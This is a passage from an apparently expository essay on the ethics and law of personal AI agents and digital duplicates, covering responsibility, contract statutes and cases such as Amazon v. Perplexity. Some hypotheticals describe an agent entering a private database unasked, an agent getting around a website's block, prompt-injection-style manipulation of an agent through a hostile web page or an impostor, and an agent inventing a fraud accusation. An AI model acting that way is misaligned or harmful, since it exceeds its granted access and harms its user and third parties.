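Problems arise when the instructions don't cover a situation. Bill may have named a candidate without saying what John should do if the candidate withdraws, or turns out to be a fraud, just before the vote. A human proxy would try to work out what Bill would want from his other views, perhaps by asking his friends. Sweeney calls the missing knowledge an epistemic gap and doubts that software can fill it as sensibly as a person would. Further instructions won't remove the problem, because nobody can foresee every situation. Telling the proxy to stop whenever it is unsure won't solve it either, because the proxy would stop too often to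 be useful, and failing to act can also do harm.

Maya's instruction to "deal with" the tradesman left a large gap of this kind. But Sweeney describes a risk that principals take, and someone who takes a risk and loses is not always wronged. If Maya knew how unreliable her agent was, she may simply have been unlucky. She would have a complaint if the provider had exaggerated the agent's reliability, or if an attacker had steered it.

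In Sweeney's most troubling example, a company might encourage staff to send AI proxies to meetings so that there is a named employee to blame when a decision goes badly. The employee would bear the responsibility while the company kept much of the control. This seems clearly to wrong the employee, even if the proxy never misquotes them.

Sweeney considers it "inevitable" that people will hold the represented person liable, which seems too strong. Maya could say that inventing a fraud conviction was as far outside her agent's errand as John's fight was outside the vote. Sweeney adds that employers answer for their employees in any case, but it is disputed whether that rule applies to software. Sweeney argues more convincingly that choosing a particular representative can reflect badly on someone even when the representative goes beyond the job. The tradesman's customers may well think less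 of Maya without asking what she told her agent to do.

A digital twin can misrepresent someone even if nobody holds them responsible for what it does. *AI Automatons* (2025) notes that poor imitations can mislead people about the person and damage their reputation, while close ones raise other problems, such as copying an artist's style or likeness. The person's lack of control over the imitation makes those problems worse. Improving a twin's accuracy therefore does not always make it less objectionable.

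*"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* argues that people should have a right not to be simulated, whether or not later harm can be proved. It discusses *Star Trek* episodes in which characters interact with simulations of real people who take no part in the encounter. Surveillance lets someone learn about a person, and profiling lets them draw inferences about her. A simulation also lets them have something like a relationship with her in her absence. The paper bases its objection on the person's autonomy and authority, not on ownership of her identity.

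A right not to be simulated without permission would explain why a woman might object to a former partner's private chatbot of her, even if it were accurate and nobody else ever saw it. The limits of such a right are less clear. People imagine arguments with absent colleagues, and novelists put their relatives into books, often without asking. A defender of the right would have to explain why a simulation that answers back is different enough to need permission.

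### People who think they are dealing with the person

Someone who mistakes a proxy for its principal forms a false belief, unlike Maya in the holiday case. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine Eve, who chats with a close friend's digital duplicate. Eve isn't talking to her friend, however good the imitation is. Voinea and colleagues argue that a close relationship has value in itself partly because both people live through it and remember it together. The duplicate can't provide that shared experience, and the friend may never learn what it told Eve.

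Many such mistakes matter much less. A hotel that receives an email signed "Maya" wants a booking and probably doesn't care who typed it. Secretaries have long written letters for their employers, and most recipients know this. Eve cares because she wanted her friend's attention. The tradesman might care too if Maya's agent apologised to him in her name, since an apology that Maya never thought about is worth very little.

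Eve might also tell her friend things she would never type into a company's product. Even if the duplicate replied kindly, she would have revealed them to software, and possibly to the firm that runs it, without choosing to.

Telling people that they are talking to a duplicate removes the deception, but they may still have other reasons to be disappointed. Voinea and colleagues describe someone who has a duplicate talk to a lonely grandparent abroad between video calls and send back a summary of each conversation. They suggest that this could be better than some alternatives. That is plausible if the grandparent understands the arrangement. If not, the comfort depends on a deception for which the grandchild is responsible.

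Responsibility is less clear when nobody planned the deception. If Maya tells her agent to answer friends as though it were her, she deceives them. If the agent copies her style and signs her name because of a default setting she never noticed, she may have been careless, but she did not intend to mislead anyone. The provider chose the default and could have made the agent identify itself.

### Whether anyone can wrong the proxy

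An attack that damages an agent wrongs it only if the attack violates a claim that belongs to the agent itself. Many philosophers think that only beings with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, can have such claims. On that view, an attack could wrong Maya's agent only if the agent had experiences and the attack was bad from its point of view. Other accounts emphasise the ability to form and care about one's own goals, or relationships with others.

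Most accounts of who can be wronged give little reason to think that present AI systems can be. An agent can pursue its user's goal without caring whether it succeeds. Its statements are poor evidence of feeling, because language models learn from human writing and can produce complaints of pain whether or not they feel any. Complaints from a digital twin are especially poor evidence, since an accurate twin of a sensitive person would complain as that person does.

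Voinea and colleagues say that duplicates "almost certainly" cannot replicate the original person's seat of consciousness. This leaves open whether a duplicate has experiences of its own, since identical twins are each conscious without sharing a consciousness.

Some philosophers leave open whether software can have feelings because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Many also accept functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Carter and Palermos rely on this idea when they argue that a Martian with silicon memory would still have a memory. Someone who agrees cannot rule out feelings in software just because it runs on silicon. They would still need evidence that an agent has states that play the role of suffering, and the fact that it stores information about a user's holidays does not provide that evidence.

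Mistreating a proxy could matter even if the proxy feels nothing. Sweeney mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that abusing an avatar harms the human it represents. A person who watched strangers humiliate her digital twin might reasonably take it personally. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* considers whether a twin could continue someone's personhood. It may not literally do so on the dominant philosophical accounts, but it might on accounts that treat personhood as partly relational. If so, an attack on the twin could wrong the person it continues, without the twin being a separate victim.

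### Principles for digital duplicates

In 2024 Danaher and Nyholm proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", meaning a rule that people with very different moral views could accept. As set out on Philosophical Disquisitions, it permits the creation and use of a digital duplicate in any context that meets five conditions:

- There is informed consent to creating the duplicate and to its ongoing use.
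- Creating and using it has at least some minimal positive value.
- Its interactions with third parties are transparent.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce harms and risks.
- There is no reason to think the situation calls for the real person's presence.

The consent condition protects the principal, and the transparency condition protects people like Eve. The last condition covers cases where transparency is not enough, such as sending a duplicate to listen to one's spouse every evening. Danaher and Nyholm think reducing risk is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. They also want the principal to be able to inspect the duplicate before its release and to withdraw consent later.

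A duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible, but one that fails a condition is not automatically forbidden. This makes the principle easier to accept but less useful in a dispute, where people usually want to know whether someone acted wrongly. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that a duplicate can also be more or less permissible, depending on how far it meets each condition.

Critics have focused on consent. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which concerns digital duplicates of Holocaust witnesses, asks whether anyone can truly consent to duplication, and raises a comparison with slavery, to which nobody can truly consent. The comparison seems too strong for a duplicate that its subject can inspect and switch off, but it has more force for one that others can copy freely, because the subject would permanently give up control.

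*Non-death loss and GenAI* proposes a separate framework for chatbots that simulate living people as they were before an illness. The framework requires consent from the represented person (or a surrogate) and from the caregiver who will use the chatbot. The paper also asks developers to recognise that the person is still alive alongside the copy. Danaher and Nyholm's principle would require telling the caregiver about the simulation, but not getting the caregiver's separate consent. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* is more favourable to the principle and treats the principle's conditions as almost a baseline checklist.

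A larger group, including both Nyholm and Sweeney, has since tried to agree on a common approach. Their 23-author paper, *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), grew out of an expert meeting in Singapore in September 2025, according to its preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes*. It recommends treating duplicates as tools for specific contexts instead of as a general-purpose technology. Its two-tier framework starts from harm and proportionality, with four supporting values: transparency, authenticity, appropriate access and "information permission". The weight of each value can vary, so authenticity might matter more in a memorial than in entertainment.

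That flexibility makes agreement easier, but two people could accept the framework and still disagree about a particular twin because they weigh the values differently. An approach based on reducing harm is also hard to reconcile with the proposed right not to be simulated, which applies even when no harm follows. A personal agent that writes to friends, buys holidays and argues with tradesmen in its user's style works across several contexts, so its provider would need different rules for each activity, and the agent would have to recognise which ones applied.

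### The files case

In Maya's second case, an impostor used her name and photograph to get a folder from her agent. The impostor lied only to the agent, which is probably the party least likely to have a complaint. Maya was not deceived, but she has a serious complaint because a stranger used her identity to take private files.

Calling the copying an assault would not help much either. Even if the agent were part of Maya's extended mind, the impostor copied the folder and left the agent working as before, so nothing she thinks with was damaged. Her claim would be stronger if the impostor had also made the agent rewrite memories she relied on every day.

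Sending the folder probably does not count as Maya's own act. On Sweeney's account, a proxy acts as its principal when it stands in for her. Here the agent treated the impostor as Maya, so it was not representing her to anyone else. She did not betray her friend's confidence in the way she would have by forwarding the letter herself. She might still be to blame for leaving it where the agent could send it.

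The friend whose diagnosis was in the letter may have the clearest complaint. The friend confided in one person, had no say in whether software could read the letter and gained nothing from Maya's use of an agent. Danaher and Nyholm's principle was not designed for an agent that only manages files. If it were applied here, the consent condition would concern Maya, not the friend. The friend would have to rely on the condition about reducing risk, which might require the agent, before sending anything to a new account, to check with Maya through a channel she already used.

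Information permission, one of the values in the consensus paper, could protect the friend more directly if it covers people who appear in someone else's records. But few people would use a personal agent if they first had to get permission from everyone who had ever written to them. More realistically, Maya would have a duty to keep obviously confidential letters from the agent, and the provider would have a duty to make that easy.

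## Statutes and court rulings on acts done by software

Maya's agent accepted and paid for a nonrefundable holiday package, so the travel company will say she has a contract, whatever moral complaint she has. She could answer that no human on either side read the terms. American legislatures rejected that argument long before language models, when the programs in question were mostly ordering systems that restocked shops and factories.

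### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has since enacted it. The Act's term for software like Maya's is "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms. In their official comments, the drafters describe such a program as a tool and generally make its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition if they arrived.

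An electronic order or signature counts as Maya's under the Act if it was her act. According to the drafters' comments, her acts include those of her electronic agent. A seller can prove that the act was hers in any way, such as by showing that a password check worked. The check is only evidence, so Maya could still show that an impostor had logged in with a stolen password.

The Act is harder to apply to prompt injection. If a hostile web page makes Maya's agent order ten cameras, the order comes from her own tool, using her credentials, but an outsider chose it. The drafters assumed that programs would do only what they were programmed to do, and they wrote no rule for a program that follows instructions from outsiders. But the Act lets a court consider the surrounding circumstances, and it would probably matter a great deal whether the camera seller had planted the page.

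Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under it, nobody can escape a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define "attributable", so whether an agent's action meets that condition depends on other law.

The 1999 Act also lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper on a seller's automated website orders 11 kettles instead of one, and the site gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly after learning of the error, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not used or benefited from them. The seller's terms cannot remove this right.

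This right helps Maya little. It covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with the other side's program, but here Maya's program did the dealing. A confirmation screen usually defeats the right as well, and her agent can click through one without showing it to her. Someone who shops through an agent therefore loses a protection she would have had if she had made the same mistake herself.

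Maya's problem is the seller's false description, not a slip, so she would turn to the ordinary law of misrepresentation. It usually lets a buyer cancel a contract if a false statement about something important led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it, even if the seller did not know the statement was false. Maya would have to persuade a court that her agent's reliance counts as hers. It would be awkward for the company to argue that what led to her agent's acceptance had nothing to do with her, since it wants to hold her to that acceptance.

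### Model rules for agents that surprise their users

Two newer sets of rules, neither legally binding on its own, deal with agents that do something their users never expected. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Under the model law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

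Under an exception in the model law, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a malfunctioning agent offers $50,000 for a secondhand bicycle, the seller cannot hold the user to the offer. The exception protects users from people who exploit an obvious malfunction, but leaves them to pay for an agent's poor judgment. It would be less useful to Sebastian Heyneman, for example, whose agent agreed to a costly sponsorship in Davos. He could say that he never expected it, but companies often buy sponsorships, and the organisers may have had no reason to suspect that he hadn't meant to.

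The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, published *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. It starts from a similar rule, that consumers generally answer for the contracts their assistants make, but it covers the other companies involved in more detail. It addresses suppliers whose assistants have conflicts of interest, consumers' control over what an assistant does, and traders who try to manipulate an assistant. It also aims to preserve the rights consumers would have if they shopped without an assistant.

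Shoppers in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, which would let them undo many of an agent's mistakes, but the right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

### Liability for harm in California and the European Union

Contract rules don't help the tradesman, who never made a contract with Maya's agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to him. It applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

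The word "used" means the law covers Maya as well as the companies. But the law removes only one defence, and the tradesman still has to prove his case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's share of the fault. Maya could not argue that her agent did it on its own, but she could argue that nobody in her position would have expected it to invent a fraud conviction. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

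The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

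The directive covers only certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes.

The list does not include bad bargains or damaged reputations. The directive's introductory text also rules out claims based only on pure economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property), invasion of privacy or discrimination. Maya therefore could not use the directive to recover the $4,800. Her friend could not use it to claim over the medical letter, because the impostor copied the file and left the original intact. The tradesman could not claim for his lost customers, but he might have a claim if the accusation caused him a diagnosable psychiatric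 illness and he could trace it to a defect in the agent.

Maya would have a good claim against the manufacturer if a defect in her agent caused it to delete her family photographs. The manufacturer would owe her the full amount even if an attacker had exploited the defect, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. But the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If her agent were exempt, Maya might have a claim only against the company behind the model, and only if the defect were in the model.

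A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with the remaining losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It would have applied to any kind of damage recognised by national law, which in many countries includes harm to reputation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and later did so. Victims of careless AI use still depend on national law and its rules of proof for those claims.

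### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A statute can make a contract made by software binding without settling what the software's user knew, and some defences depend on that knowledge. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that set prices automatically. The software's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price, for when the software had too little market data.

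In April 2017 an oversight during an update left Quoine's own pricing program unable to read outside prices, and soon few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough security for their loans, and began buying ether for their accounts at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin before anyone noticed. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

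Quoine relied on the rule that a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. But the programs had no beliefs, and the people were not watching. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price expecting that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and meaning to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, and that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms of the contracts, so Quoine lost on the contract claim.

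One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suited these programs because they were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had typed in the price, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking. But nobody typed the sentence about the beach that the travel company's sales agent sent to Maya's agent. If a court looked only at the state of mind of whoever built the sales agent, it might find no one who knew of the lie. Mance's question does not depend on finding such a person, so it fits language models better. It also resembles the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin favour for programs without intentions.

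### Companies that put software in front of the public

A Canadian tribunal had less difficulty ruling on a chatbot's false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give refunds for travel already taken. Air Canada refused to pay.

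The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without reasonable care to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Air Canada had not explained why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

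The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and Air Canada presented little evidence. Its reasoning is simple, though, and would help Maya against the travel company, which also had software answer its customers. Her argument would need one more step, because Moffatt read the false statement himself and she did not. The case is a much weaker guide to Maya's own liability, because she bought help with her errands, whereas an airline chooses what its chatbot tells the public and profits from it.

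*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier of the software rather than a company using it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and every one turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, although it was not his prospective employer.

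In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley's claim against Workday to go forward. American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. Lin saw no reason to treat the job differently because software did it. The agent in her ruling is Workday, not its software, so the ruling is consistent with the traditional view that a program cannot be an agent.

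The court decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Its reasoning also depends on statutes that mention agents, and no similar statute makes the provider of Maya's software liable for a false review. The case does show that a court will consider what a supplier's product does, not just whether the supplier is called a "software vendor".

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The ruling closest to Maya's situation involves an agent that ordinary shoppers use through their own accounts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued the next month. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to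 suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. To win under the federal Act, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Everyone agreed that Comet's users had let the Assistant into their accounts. The parties disputed whether Amazon's refusal mattered more than the users' permission, and who was accessing Amazon's computers.

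On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, to apply while the case continues. The order, described in eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit found that once Facebook had told a company to stop, the company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. By that reasoning, a shopper's consent could not replace Amazon's.

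The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week to allow an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the hearing in June, one of the appeal judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon would have had a strong case under that comparison, but the panel adopted a different one on 4 August, when it vacated the injunction.

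The judges first interpreted the word "whoever" in the federal Act. They took it to mean a person, which in law includes a company, and decided that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then had to decide which of two possible persons was using the tool. Following an earlier Supreme Court case, they defined access as entering a computer system, and looked at how Comet communicates.

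Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. When a user asks the Assistant to find something, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then contacts Amazon from the user's machine. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the panel found the clearest account of this arrangement in a brief from outside groups, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

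The California claim failed with the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that Amazon had claimed the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a shopper. That would harm the shopper, whom Amazon did not represent.

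The ruling assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far and was not a final judgment. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims". Someone whom the Assistant harmed could therefore still sue Perplexity for negligence without disputing what the panel said about access.

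The result also depends on Comet's design. Cooley notes that it might change if a company had more control over its agent or its servers contacted the website directly. Many agents run in a provider's data centre instead of on the user's laptop. A shopper could give one of those agents the same request and the same permission, yet the provider might now be the one accessing Amazon. That distinction makes sense for a law about entering computers, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for a bad purchase or a false review. Maya's agent runs on her laptop, so if it visited Amazon, she would be the one accessing the site under the panel's reasoning, even more clearly than Comet's users were.

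### What the ruling means for users

A ruling that the user accesses Amazon helps Perplexity, but it could expose the user to legal claims. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Comet's users. The judges had considered the risk to users and invoked lenity, the principle that courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made criminals of people who used agents.

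Another defence for an ordinary shopper is that she is entitled to enter her own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate in return for money had not broken the federal Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. A shopper who breaks a website's rules about how she may shop seems to be in a similar position. Her defence would be weaker if the website had closed her account, or if it had blocked her agent and the agent had got around the block.

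Breach of contract is the more realistic risk. The panel noted in a footnote that its decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could suspend a customer's account under those terms, which many people would mind far more than the remote chance of a lawsuit. Goldman worries that if websites rely more on such terms, people could break them unintentionally unless they check the rules of every service they visit. An agent increases that risk because it may visit dozens of sites for one errand, and its user may never learn which ones.

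The federal Act's requirement of intent could also leave nobody liable. Suppose Maya asks for a cheap hotel and her agent, without being told to, gets into a booking company's private database. The agent isn't a person, Maya didn't intend to enter the database, and the foundation that maintains OpenClaw never contacted the database. John Hinderaker, another of the appeal judges, asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not need an answer, because Comet's users had asked Comet to shop on Amazon. The booking company would have to sue for carelessness instead and, like the tradesman, would face a dispute over who had been careless.

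### Back in the district court

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the district court.

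On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This is an allegation, but the August ruling rested on evidence about how the Assistant works, so new evidence on that point could reopen the question of access.

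Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon showed customers this notice although its dispute was with Meta, which had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

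Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has merit, although its complaints about agents may also reflect its interest in keeping shoppers on pages that carry its advertising. A seller who knows it is dealing with software can ask for confirmation of an unusual order. Under UNCITRAL's exception for unexpected actions, what the seller knew could also decide whether the user has to pay.

### The Federal Trade Commission

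Regulators can act against a provider without waiting for a victim to sue. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a proposed FTC policy statement treats the agency's current concerns about AI mainly as a matter of deception. Companies have marketed their systems as producing the best output they can, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim for accuracy.

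Under the proposal, a wrong output alone does not necessarily break the law. A company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how often its system goes wrong, or if the errors arise because it designed the system to pursue aims that conflict with what users reasonably expect. If the FTC applied the same distinction to an agent's actions, an unwanted booking would not automatically put the agent's provider in breach. The provider would be much more likely to be in breach if it had advertised the agent as safe to use a payment card unsupervised while knowing that it often overspent, or if the agent secretly favoured sellers that paid commission.

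The FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, in an order that the FTC finalised in 2025. Such cases concern promises to customers, and the tradesman was not a customer of Maya's provider. A fine or a corrected advertisement would also not bring back the customers he lost.

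### Cases against individuals

The defendants in all these disputes were companies, and most of the systems belonged to them. No reported judgment appears to have held a private individual liable for what a personal agent did to someone else. The Ninth Circuit panel said in August 2026 that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

Judges have, however, penalised people who relied on AI in their work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and defended the citations when the judge questioned them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Many similar cases have followed. The lawyers had put their names to a document they could have checked, and they had a professional duty to the court to check it. Maya's case is different because she never saw the review and owes the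 tradesman only the care that the law expects of anyone.

People like Maya could still be held liable, even though there are no judgments against them. Personal agents with wide access are new, lawsuits take years, and many losses are too small to justify suing. Companies also have more money, so they are more attractive to sue. A seller who sued a user over an agent's booking could rely on the 1999 Act, under which the booking is the user's own.

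## Fraud, identity theft and deepfake law: who counts as the victim

A seller may be able to hold Maya to a booking that only her software agreed to, but someone who lies to that software hasn't necessarily defrauded anyone. Fraud in England and Germany once required a human to believe the lie, and both countries had to change their laws as machines took over the work of clerks.

### Lying to a machine

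To prove a deception offence under England's Theft Acts of 1968 and 1978, a prosecutor had to show that a false statement had misled somebody into handing over property or providing a service. In a written statement recorded in Hansard (2004), the UK government acknowledged that this left a loophole, because a machine "has no mind" and so nobody can deceive it. For example, someone who gave a website false details to get data that others paid for had not obtained a service by deception.

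Goods were less of a problem because taking them could be charged as theft. A customer who put foreign coins into a vending machine and took the chocolate was a thief, since the owner had not agreed to sell it for foreign coins. But a theft charge did not apply to someone who downloaded data, because the owner still had their copy.

The UK's *Fraud Act 2006* replaced the deception offences. A person now commits fraud by dishonestly making a representation that is untrue or misleading, knowing that it is or might be, in order to make a gain or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), it makes no difference whether they make it to a human or submit it to a "system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". Parliament had in mind people who type a stolen number into a card terminal, but the words also describe Maya's agent, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a language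 model can hold a false belief.

Many of the older offences required the victim to have been deceived, as New Law Journal notes, whereas the new one depends on what the fraudster intended. It can therefore cover lies that have no effect, such as the booking site's false notice that only two rooms were left. Whoever dishonestly wrote that notice to win bookings could be guilty of fraud, even if only Maya's agent read it and she lost nothing.

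The holiday case is harder to prosecute if the travel company's own AI made up the beach. Section 2(5) covers lies told to a machine, but a prosecutor still needs a person who made the representation and knew that it might be false. That person might be a manager who had seen the AI invent sea views before and left it running because it sold more holidays, but would not be a manager who had no reason to suspect it.

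German law took a different route. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the criminal code, still requires a person whose mistake leads them to part with assets. That person and the loser need not be the same, so a swindler who tricks a shop assistant defrauds the shop's owner. In 1986 the legislature added section 263a for cases in which no human makes a mistake. It punishes anyone who seeks an unlawful gain and damages another's assets by influencing the result of data processing, in one of four ways:

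- setting up a program incorrectly;
- using incorrect or incomplete data;
- using data without authorisation;
- otherwise influencing the process without authorisation.

The victim of computer fraud is whoever loses assets. German courts generally decide whether a use of data was "unauthorised" by imagining a human clerk in the computer's place and asking whether the defendant would have deceived that clerk. A thief who withdraws cash with a stolen card and PIN therefore commits computer fraud, but an account holder who overdraws with her own card does not.

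### The person whose name the thief used

These fraud laws do little for someone whose name a fraudster used without taking their money. American federal law had the same weakness until 1998. It dealt mainly with false documents, and in practice it treated the banks and shops that lost money as the victims. That year, the Identity Theft and Assumption Deterrence Act made it a crime to use another person's identifying details, without lawful authority, in connection with another offence. The person whose details were used became a victim too, whether or not they had lost money. Congress also told the Federal Trade Commission to take complaints from these victims and help them.

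The 2001 Supreme Court case *TRW v. Andrews* shows how identity theft can harm the person impersonated. In 1993 Adelaide Andrews filled in a form at a doctor's office in California. The receptionist, Andrea Andrews, copied her details, moved to Las Vegas and applied for credit with Adelaide's social security number. Several times a company asked the credit bureau TRW for a report, and TRW sent Adelaide's. Adelaide found out two years later, when she tried to refinance her home. She sued TRW, saying that its errors had cost her money, taken up her time and caused her distress. The Court ruled that she was too late to sue over two of the disclosures, because the time limit had started before she knew about them. Congress has since changed that rule.

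In a case like this, a lender that never gets its money back bears the financial loss. The impersonated person has a damaged credit record, which can prevent her from getting a mortgage, and spends weeks persuading strangers that she didn't run up the debts. Since 2008 federal courts have been able to order identity thieves to pay for the time victims reasonably spend repairing the damage, but this helps only if the police catch the thief and the thief has money.

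A 2004 law created the offence of aggravated identity theft, which adds two years in prison when someone uses another person's identification during certain other felonies. The Supreme Court has narrowed it twice. Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen who worked at a steel plant in Illinois, had given his employer false papers with numbers that belonged to other people. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the identification belonged to a real person. Without that knowledge he was not guilty of the aggravated offence, even though his ignorance did not reduce any harm to the owners of the numbers.

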